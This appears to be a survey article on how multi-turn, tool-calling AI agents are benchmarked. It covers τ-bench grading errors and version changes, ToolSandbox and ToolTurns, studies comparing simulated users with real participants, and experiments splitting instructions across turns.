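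Other tasks had wrong answers. Princeton researchers run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on many tests. Their page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems. Some expected answers contain the wrong passenger details, and others have the agent cancel a flight when the policy forbids it. A few tasks ask for changes to flights on dates that have already passed. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* uses the remaining 26 tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points. The best agent scores 83.1% on them.

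HAL also removed the scores of one of its own agents on 8 December 2025, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page. The agent's prompt included worked examples, and the file they came from contained tasks from the test. An agent that has seen the solution to a task may just repeat it, so a high score no longer shows that it can handle new customers.

Some errors were in the code that runs the test. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that HAL had graded only about half of its general-purpose agent's conversations. τ-bench grades a conversation when it formally ends, for example when the simulated user writes the stop marker. HAL's agent often sent a closing message and quit before then, and HAL recorded the ungraded conversations as failures.

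Liu graded the missing conversations from the stored records. On the 41 tasks whose reference solutions use the database, the general-purpose agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43% across nine models, and this eliminated its 13-point deficit against an agent built for τ-bench. Much of the gain came from tasks that can be passed without changing the database, but 23 of the newly graded successes required a change, which the agent had made.

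The stored records were misleading too. The grader runs the reference calls in the same environment as the agent to work out the correct database. As a result, 68% of HAL's airline records listed those calls among the agent's own. In 58 records, the agent had made no calls but appeared to have made every correct one. HAL's team confirmed the findings within five weeks and added warnings to its pages, but as of 3 November 2026 it had not changed the archived scores.

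### Why scores from different versions don't mix

GPT-4.1's results show how much can lie behind the label "τ-bench airline":

| Version | Who ran it | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 tasks | HAL, general-purpose agent | 16% |
| Original, 50 tasks | HAL, agent built for τ-bench | 36% |
| τ² | Barres and colleagues | 56% |
| τ² | Reported by Modecrua and colleagues | 49.4% |

The last row is from Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained models on the original airline tasks, tested them on the τ²-bench versions and labelled the results "Tau-Bench". They describe the two sets as non-overlapping, but τ²-bench's airline tasks are revisions of the original ones, so part of the reported improvement may come from familiarity with the tasks.

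The same conversation can get a different score under a different release of the benchmark. Version 1.0.0 (τ³-bench) changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 stored conversations, 77 verdicts changed, some to pass and others to fail. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

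The next release, 1.0.1, corrected the grading of banking tasks, and regrading moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Sierra had warned that banking scores from before and after this release were not comparable, but it gave no such warning about the airline changes. Regrading can also produce badly wrong scores. For four files of telecom results, the software failed to recognize the type of agent and rebuilt the test without the phone's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and no error stopped the run.

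The simulated user is another part of the test that can change. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* used Qwen3-235B as the simulated user and warns that its scores are not comparable with published ones for that reason. Someone who combines scores from several versions can't tell whether a newer model scored higher because it is better or because the tasks had been corrected and the simulated user made fewer mistakes. A fair comparison runs both models on the same release, with the same simulated user and the same number of attempts. Regrading old conversations takes fewer resources, but it can't undo the effects of faulty instructions that the simulated user has already followed.

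### Milestones and forbidden events

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) checks events during a conversation as well as at the end, since a final check alone doesn't reveal where an agent went wrong. It has 1,032 test cases and 34 tools, and each case lists milestones the agent must reach. When the user wants to text a friend, for example, the agent must look up the contact before sending the message. The list fixes the order only where it matters, so the agent can do independent steps in any order.

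ToolSandbox also has "minefields", events that must not happen. Suppose Ana asks an agent to move her flight to Saturday, and the agent cancels her hotel by mistake and then restores the booking. The final data could look correct, but a minefield for hotel cancellations would detect the cancellation. Milestones also give partial credit to an agent that found the right flight but failed to book it, whereas τ-bench would record only a failure.

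This makes each case more work to write because the designer has to anticipate which events are essential. An agent that finds a valid route around a milestone may also lose credit. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) instead adds audits to τ-bench. They check whether the agent's actions followed the policy and, separately, whether what it told the customer about the policy was true.

### Three requests in a row

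τ-bench, τ²-bench and ToolSandbox all use a few dozen tools at most. Gholami and colleagues built ToolTurns, published in November 2026, to test conversations over a much larger catalogue. It has 2,620 problems and 11,004 functions, and the agent can choose from an average of 26.5 functions in each problem.

Every problem consists of three requests. The first leaves out details that the agent needs. In one problem, the user has heard about a big game coming up and wants to know when it is. The game is a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October, but the simulated user reveals this only when the agent asks. After the agent answers, the simulated user generates a related question, and later another. Because these follow-ups depend on the agent's answers, different agents face different questions.

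The functions return StableToolBench's stored or simulated results instead of contacting real services. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads each request, the tool results and the answer, and decides whether the agent fully met the user's need, since there is no expected final database to compare against. The judge also scores the whole dialogue from 0 to 1 on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability.

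| Agent | Requests met | All three met | First request | Second follow-up | Dialogue quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 68.6% | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% | 37.7% | 74.1% | 64.8% | 0.685 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 36.4% | 73.5% | 63.5% | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.5% | 33.9% | 67.7% | 62.0% | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.0% | 29.0% | 65.8% | 60.1% | 0.709 |
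| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.9% | 29.3% | 67.6% | 57.5% | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.0% | 25.1% | 65.2% | 50.3% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 26.0% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 24.9% | 65.2% | 49.0% | 0.693 |

Claude Opus 4.8 met 69.6% of requests and completed 39.8% of whole dialogues. If success on each request were independent of success on the others, it would have completed about 34%. The difference is probably because some problems are easier throughout, or because an agent that finds the right function early keeps benefiting from it.

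All nine agents did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Agents may lose track as a conversation goes on, but some of the decline may arise because the judge is given only the tool results from the current request. If an agent reuses a game's date that it looked up two requests earlier, the judge may treat the date as invented. Gholami and colleagues have not measured how much of the decline this explains. GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped sharply partly because, in 56% of its dialogues, it wrote an answer as plain text instead of calling the function that marks a request as finished.

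Dialogue quality did not predict success well. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical order. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest quality score but the second-lowest success rate, while GLM-5.2 ranked second on success and seventh on quality. GPT-5.4 mini made few calls and wrote coherent answers, which raised its efficiency and consistency scores even when the user didn't get what they wanted. On one problem, it scored 0.925 for quality but failed all three requests.

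Both measures come from the same judge, so ToolTurns' success rates are less certain than rates from a database check. The judge agreed with human annotators substantially on success (κ = 0.68) and moderately on quality (κ = 0.53). The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the nine agents evaluated, although it came last on success. Another model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the user, and an extra step checked its messages and rewrote faulty ones. In a separate trial, human annotators preferred the rewritten message in 76 of 120 pairs.

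## Real people in place of the simulated user

In 2026, two groups of researchers recruited people to take the simulated customer's place in τ-bench. Each participant read the instructions that the simulated customer would have received, for example to return a lamp and accept a gift card if necessary, and then chatted with the agent. The tasks, the agent and the automatic scoring stayed the same, so a systematic difference in success comes from the customer's side of the conversation.

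*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used all 165 of τ-bench's original airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Its 451 participants, all living in the US, produced three conversations per task. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used only 18 retail tasks and an older agent, GPT-4o, but recruited participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

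### How simulated customers behave

Zhou and colleagues compared people and simulators on four kinds of behaviour, which they measured by counting words and patterns in the customers' messages:

| Behaviour | What they counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, very short replies | 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, against 1.0% of GPT-4o's |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, and people gave 2.6 |
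| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions | GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of messages, and people in 7.3% |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, and people in 8.4% |

Each count becomes a score from 0 to 100:

```
score = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of the two values)
```

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. The score for each behaviour is the average over its counts.

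The User-Sim Index is the average of six numbers: the four behaviour scores, a score for how well the agent's success rates match, and a score for how well the customers' ratings of the agent match. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 simulators, the calculation is

```
(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0
```

When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of participants with one another, the score was 92.7, so 100 is not a realistic target. More capable models were not reliably more humanlike. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

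In one retail task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant needed eight turns to finish, and GPT-4o needed three. Across all tasks, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

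Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to act more like a person by revealing information gradually, varying its tone and showing frustration, but this did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the simulator became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed doubt about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people.

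In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) found a similar conflict when they reused 483 of the human conversations. With GPT-5.4 mini as the customer, the plain simulator's success rate differed from people's by 9 percentage points. Adding personas from a method called PPol made it much harder for a judge model to tell the customer from a person, but widened the gap to 22 points. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method did better with some models, so personas don't always make outcomes less accurate. A tester who wants accurate success rates still has to check them directly.

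### Ratings after the conversation

The participants also filled in a survey about the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and scored the experience much higher than the participants did. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the scale, and its overall scores by 18%. It scored task completion slightly lower than the participants did.

τ-bench's automatic pass or fail had little to do with what participants thought. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The association between the two verdicts was 0.168 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect (Cramér's V). Ratings for efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again looked almost the same whether the conversation had passed or failed.

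The check cannot replace a measure of satisfaction, but that doesn't mean it was usually wrong. A participant can easily miss a refund that went to the wrong card, though some of τ-bench's expected answers are also faulty.

### Different simulators, different people

Before testing with human participants, Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with different simulators, keeping everything else the same. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training, so the difference isn't necessarily due to how it plays a customer.

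GPT-4o succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants on the 18 selected tasks. The rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety spoken by many Black Americans. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

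The cause is unclear. The first group were all White and the second all Black, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between them. The two groups' messages were similar in length, politeness and number of questions. But the agent made the right kind of call with a wrong argument in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, against 25.2% with the first group. A benchmark with one simulated customer gives a single success rate, so it would not show this difference.

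Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

### Calibration error

A simulator can match people's average success rate and still be wrong about which tasks are hard. Seshadri and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels, according to how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They then computed a calibration error:

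```
calibration error = sum over all difficulty levels of
      (share of the human conversations at that level)
    × |success with people − success with the simulator|
```

Here is the calculation for two of the levels with US participants, giving each half the weight:

| Success with the simulator | Success with people | Difference | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 | 15.4 |
| 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 | 10.5 |
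| **Calibration error** | | | **25.9** |

The average success rates for these two levels are 30.0% with the simulator and 34.9% with people, 4.9 points apart. The simulator underestimates success on the first level and overestimates it on the second, so the errors mostly cancel in the average. The calibration error adds up the sizes of the errors, regardless of their direction.

Across all six levels, the error was 15.1 points for US participants. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulator is a worse substitute for the second group.

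### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators make the test too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues find that they make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 165, airline and retail | 18 retail tasks, three per difficulty level |
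| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Basis for difficulty levels | Average success across all simulators | Five runs with one simulator |
| Success with simulators | Mostly above 63.6%, up to 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Success with people in the US | 63.6% | 45.2% |

The overall results agree in direction. On the 18 tasks, the simulator's success rate was about five points higher than US participants', though speakers of Standard American English did as well as the simulator.

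The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference in size. Seshadri and colleagues took equal numbers of tasks from each difficulty level, which gave hard tasks more weight than they have in the full benchmark. With the same agent and simulator, success was 67.8% on all the retail tasks and 50.0% on the selected ones. If simulators underestimate success on the hardest tasks, a sample with more of those tasks will show less inflation overall. GPT-5.2 is also a stronger agent than GPT-4o, so fewer tasks were probably nearly impossible for it.

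The way Seshadri and colleagues formed the levels could also create some of the apparent pessimism. A task with a 30% chance of success will fail five times in a row about one time in six (0.7^5 = 0.17). It is then placed in the 0% level, and people will appear to do better on it than the simulator even if they behave identically. When the researchers reran the simulator with instructions to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. They attribute this to the new prompt, but chance could account for some of it. Zhou and colleagues averaged over many simulators, so their difficulty levels depend much less on luck.

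Chance probably doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. The success rate across all retail tasks is about 68% with this simulator, so tasks that scored 60% through bad luck would tend to score higher on another run. The simulator probably gave scores that were too high on these tasks, but there were only three of them, so the result may not apply to moderately difficult tasks in general.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the calibration error to expect between groups of people, which was 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was also 8.1 points, even though its index was only 60.3, and GPT-4o's error was 9.6. The large gap between simulators and people on the index therefore comes mostly from behaviour and ratings. A tester who only needs success rates could reasonably choose a simulator with a low index if its calibration error is also low.

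### Whether the simulator follows its instructions

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) test whether the simulated customer follows its instructions. They ran 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks from τ-bench's successors with GPT-5.5 as the agent and seven simulators. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six criteria per task from the customer's private instructions, then graded each conversation against them. A simulator's User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion.

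GPT-5.5's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the simulator, and the simulator had broken an instruction in 24.4% of the successful conversations. On telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini played the customer, but Sonnet's fidelity score was 47.4% and GPT-4.1 mini's was 73.7%. The agent's success rate is therefore a poor measure of the simulator's fidelity.

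The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information too early. One opened with a name and phone number before the agent had asked for either, although the instructions said to wait. In successful conversations, agents made about one fewer tool call when the customer did this. Early disclosure had little effect on whether agents passed, with success 4.3 points lower on average, and whether it rose or fell varied by simulator and domain. Customers abandoned or changed their goal much less often, but doing so lowered success by about 51 points.

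These results cast some doubt on Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that simulators inflate success rates partly by giving the agent all the information at once. If that had a large effect, early disclosure should have raised GPT-5.5's success rate. Mistakes by the human participants may matter more. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator.

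A simulator can score high on fidelity and still be unrealistic, because real customers often give their name and number without being asked. The scores are also somewhat too high. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated customer skipped an action the task required, yet 23 of these conversations met every criterion.

### Cost, rankings and assigned goals

Simulators are far cheaper than people. Gemma 31B, which had the second-highest fidelity score in Jain and Sandhu's test, cost about 1.75 cents per conversation, or less than $7 to play the customer in all 375 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, 375 conversations would take about 60 hours. A developer can also rerun the same simulator after every change to an agent, whereas a new group of participants would differ from the previous one.

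A simulator used to choose between agents only has to rank them correctly. It can raise every agent's success rate by ten points and still do so. Neither of the two τ-bench studies can test whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each had people talk to only one agent. Other tasks provide some encouraging evidence. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers mathematics tutoring and document writing, the best simulators' ratings of assistants correlated with people's ratings at 0.7.

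Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six simulators on 351 sessions in which real users had worked with agents on apps, documents and designs. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* ranked nine agents most similarly to the ranking based on real users' reactions, with about 83% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's τ of 0.67), but it was not the one that most resembled users. The team also planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did not reliably detect any of them, so a simulator can sound like a typical user and still give misleading feedback.

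Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

Even then, participants who act out assigned goals only approximate real customers. Ana knows which day she wants to fly, but someone told to play her may misread the date and ask for the wrong flight. Some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on customers may be mistakes of this kind, which would make the agent look worse than it would with real customers. But Ana would be spending her own money, so she might check the booking more carefully or argue harder over a fee. The studies can't show which effect is larger.

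Records of people pursuing their own goals avoid this problem, and they also show a wide gap between simulated and real behavior. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) uses 31,865 real online shopping sessions. Prompted language models predicted the shoppers' actions correctly only 11.86% of the time, and a small model trained on real sessions reached 17.26%.

Training on real conversations can make a simulator sound realistic to people. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, fine-tuned small models on about 88,000 technical support chats from a telecommunications company. Volunteers rated the best model's conversations about as realistic as real ones, and those of the much larger GPT-4o mini as the least realistic. A trained classifier still distinguished the best model's conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time. Because the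 same model also played the support worker, the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would succeed as often with this simulator as with the company's customers.

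## The same task given in one turn and in several

To isolate the effect of turns, researchers have to give a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once over several. If a model scores 90% on single function calls and 60% on a customer service test, some or all of the gap may come from the second test's longer tasks, company policies, error-prone simulated customer and different scoring. Comparing turns within one test can also mislead. Agents did worse on ToolTurns' follow-ups than on its first requests, but the follow-ups were new questions and may have been harder.

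### One instruction cut into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions from existing single-turn tests and cut each one into pieces that together carry the same information. Ana's complete order for a ticket might become:

```
complete:  Book Ana Reis on flight XY482 on 12 March 2027,
           in economy, with one checked bag.

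pieces:    1. I'd like to book a flight for Ana Reis.
           2. The flight is XY482.
           3. She's leaving on 12 March 2027.
           4. Economy is fine.
           5. She has one bag to check.
```

They then tested each model in three conditions:

- Full: the original instruction, in one message.
- Joined-up: all the pieces, as a list in one message.
- Split: no more than one piece per turn.

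The joined-up condition tests whether the rewording itself lowers scores. A language model proposed the pieces, and the researchers reviewed every set by hand. They had already discarded instructions whose scores in the joined-up condition fell below 80% of those in the full condition, which is partly why scores in the two conditions are similar.

In the split condition, GPT-4o mini plays the user and chooses the piece that best fits the conversation. If the model asks about the cabin, the user gives that piece. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out. The model gets credit for its best attempt, so it could have five chances at Ana's booking, but only one in the other conditions. The researchers didn't tell the models that the information would arrive gradually.

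The six tasks were writing Python code, database queries, function calls, solutions to math problems, captions for tables, and summaries with citations. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times per condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower in the split condition than in the full one, but only about 5% lower in the joined-up one. GPT-4.1's results are typical:

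| Task | Full | Joined-up | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 39% is a relative drop, so a model that scored 90 would fall to about 55. The paper's introduction mentions a fall from 90% to 65%, but that is a relative drop of 28% and doesn't match the detailed results.

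The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary conversations. They think real users would cause larger drops because they also misunderstand things and give up. This is plausible, but real users also correct a model when they see it going wrong, which the simulated user rarely did.

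### Aptitude and unreliability

Because each instruction was run ten times, Laban and colleagues could separate two reasons for a lower average. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, or roughly its score on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between a good run and a bad one. Here are ten invented scores for one summary in each condition, from lowest to highest:

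```
full:    80  80  85  85  90  90  90  90  95  95     average 88
split:   20  20  35  40  55  60  65  75  85  85     average 54
```

With ten scores, the 90th percentile lies between the two highest and the 10th between the two lowest. The calculation is then:

```
full:    aptitude = 95     unreliability = 95 − 80 = 15
split:   aptitude = 85     unreliability = 85 − 20 = 65
```

In this example the average falls by 39%, but aptitude falls by only 11%. Most of the damage comes from bad runs.

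The real results followed this pattern, with aptitude 16% lower and unreliability 112% higher in the split condition than in the full one. In split conversations, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart, for strong and weak models alike.

The small loss of aptitude shows only that models can still solve most of the split tasks at least occasionally. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 and 100, and on these a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as a model that always succeeds. The rise in unreliability rules out the possibility that splitting made some instructions impossible and left the others unaffected. In that case, the average would have fallen without any rise in unreliability.

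Reducing the randomness in the models' outputs didn't make them reliable in split conversations. With the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero for both the user and the model, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still had an unreliability of about 30, compared with 3 and 7 in the full condition. A small difference in an early reply can change the replies that follow.

Splitting a task across just two turns can lower a model's scores, especially its worst ones. Laban and colleagues split 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces, delivered over separate turns. When GPT-4o received an instruction in two turns instead of one, its 10th percentile score fell from 81 to 38, while its 90th percentile score fell only from 100 to 87.

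### Function calls

The function-calling task uses 105 of BFCL's parallel items, which require several calls to the same function. In one example, the user wants a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. Across the 15 models, the average score was 90.0 in the full condition, 89.5 in the joined-up one and 50.8 in the split one. Some of the strongest models did especially badly in the split condition, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 97.8 to 36.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 95.4 to 33.3, while Cohere's Command A fell from 98.5 to 72.0.

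The scoring may exaggerate this drop, because BFCL's checker fails any answer with a missing call. If a model writes the Taylor Swift call in one turn and only the Maroon 5 call in the next, neither answer contains both. In a real application this could be the right behaviour, because the first call would already have run, and repeating it could, for example, buy the same seat twice. We can't tell from the averages how many failures are of this kind.

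### What goes wrong

One likely cause of the overall drop is that models answer too early. On the code and math tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth. An early answer has to include guesses about missing details, and the model may then build on those guesses. This correlation doesn't prove that answering early lowers scores, because models may also wait longer on some problems than on others.

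Other patterns also suggest that models hold on to old drafts. Correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than correct programs from the full condition. Models also cited documents from the middle of the conversation less often. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations in which the task had been split across turns, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but the function-calling score rose by 0.223 and the code score fell by 0.133.

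The gain on function calls fits the suspicion about scoring, because a model that can no longer see its earlier calls has to write all of them in the final answer, as the checker requires. It also fits the simpler explanation that the earlier calls contained mistakes. Code probably got worse because the model could no longer see its earlier draft, which is often useful.

Deleting a model's replies is a poor general remedy. On tasks with right or wrong answers, it fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail. Li and colleagues also tried blanking one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and at least one of these edits helped in 151 of them. They tried about six edits per conversation, so some would have helped by luck. Luck doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because on a smaller set the edited conversations scored 0.085 higher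 on average than conversations rerun without the edit.

Repeating what the user has said helps more. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in the split condition and 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message. When the user sent a final message listing everything and saying the earlier answers were wrong, the score rose to 76.6, still far below the 93.0 it got with full instructions in one turn. Telling GPT-4o in advance that it could ask for clarification added only about one point. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the user's instruction from the dialogue. A user can do much the same by asking the model to list all the requirements so far and pasting the list into a new chat.

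### Results on newer models

The 39% figure comes from models released by early 2025. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later tested newer models on the same six tasks and found a 33% drop. On Python code, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li and colleagues also reran the six tasks but scored only the final answer. The gap between full and split scores was smallest for GPT-5.6 Luna, at 0.137, and largest for Qwen3-14B, at 0.224. These are absolute differences, so they will look smaller than the relative drop of 39% even where the decline in performance is similar.

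Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the tasks with right or wrong answers for a benchmark called Intent-Eval. The average accuracy of eight models fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% in split conversations, a relative drop of 40%. The eight include some small and older models, so the individual results are more useful:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, split | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, split |
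|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Math problems | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Function calls | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

Luna almost closed the gap on code but lost more than half its accuracy on database queries and function calls. The test may again account for part of these losses. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on split database queries, and such different models would probably not score so alike unless something in the conversations or the scoring limited them all. The function calls come from the same parallel BFCL items, so the doubt about partial answers applies to them too. Averaging the drop across tasks therefore hides real progress on some and may overstate the problem on others.

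### Preferred answers after several turns

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for preference. Its benchmark, TurnWiseEval, takes prompts from AlpacaEval and adds earlier turns on related subjects, for a total of up to eight user messages. In one example, a user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports, then asks the model to describe the last seconds of a championship game as a commentator, which makes sense without the first request.

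An older version of GPT-4 wrote the assistant's earlier replies, so every model starts from the same history, as in a recorded-history test of function calls. The model under test writes only the last answer. GPT-4.1 then makes two comparisons:

1. It compares the answer with GPT-4's answer to the same prompt on its own. The tester can set this win rate beside the model's ordinary AlpacaEval score, which uses the same opponent.
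2. It compares the answer with the model's own answer to the prompt on its own. A win rate of 50% means that the earlier turns made no difference overall.

| Model | Against GPT-4, after several turns | Against GPT-4, single prompt | Against its own single-turn answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5% | 88.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 83.5% | 47.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 52.4% | 60.1% | 34.0% |
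| Qwen3 8B | 48.9% | 49.7% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 16.3% | 40.2% |

GPT-5 Chat's win rate against GPT-4 fell five points when the task was given over several turns, and the judge preferred its single-turn answer to its multi-turn one about 60% of the time. The second comparison is more sensitive because it directly compares two answers from the same model. The two comparisons can point in different directions. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better against GPT-4 after several turns, but the judge usually preferred its single-turn answer. Only the win rates against GPT-4 are adjusted for length, so the judge may prefer some models' single-turn answers partly because those models write shorter answers later in a conversation. Each score also comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

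These losses are much smaller than the drop that Laban and colleagues found, mainly because the two tests make different demands:

| | Split instructions | TurnWiseEval |
|---|---|---|
| Last message | One piece of the task | A complete request |
| Earlier replies | The model's own, often wrong | GPT-4's |
| What the model must do | Combine details from every turn | Answer well despite, or with help from, the earlier turns |
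| Score | Correctness | A judge's preference |

A model could ignore the whole history in TurnWiseEval and still give a good answer, but in a split conversation it would not know what the task was. Laban and colleagues' results support this explanation. They added a translation task in which each turn supplied two more sentences of a document, and neither model tested did worse than when given the whole document at once. Each sentence could be translated on its own, so the models didn't have to revise earlier work.

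The scales also differ, because a model can lose a preference vote for an answer that is only slightly duller, but it loses a point on function calls only when a call is wrong. Neither test measures whether people like how a model handles a whole conversation. In TurnWiseEval the model cannot ask a question or react to an earlier answer, and the split tests score only the final product.

### When users change their minds

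In a split conversation, everything the user has said remains true. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also let the user revise a detail, such as moving a hotel search from Bergen to Oslo, or switch to a related task, such as finding a flight to the same city.

Each conversation is built backwards from its final task, which comes from an existing benchmark and has a known answer, so the final answer, the only one that counts, can be scored automatically. A language model invents earlier tasks that lead naturally to the final one and details that the user will later correct. In the main experiment, the user reveals a detail twice, revises one twice and switches tasks twice, which makes up to seven turns.

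The table gives accuracy with the complete task in one message, followed by accuracy at the end of the conversation:

| Model | Math problems | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5% | 80 → 71% | 65 → 57% | 86 → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0% | 75 → 72% | 51 → 40% | 86 → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5% | 75 → 68% | 55 → 52% | 86 → 72% |
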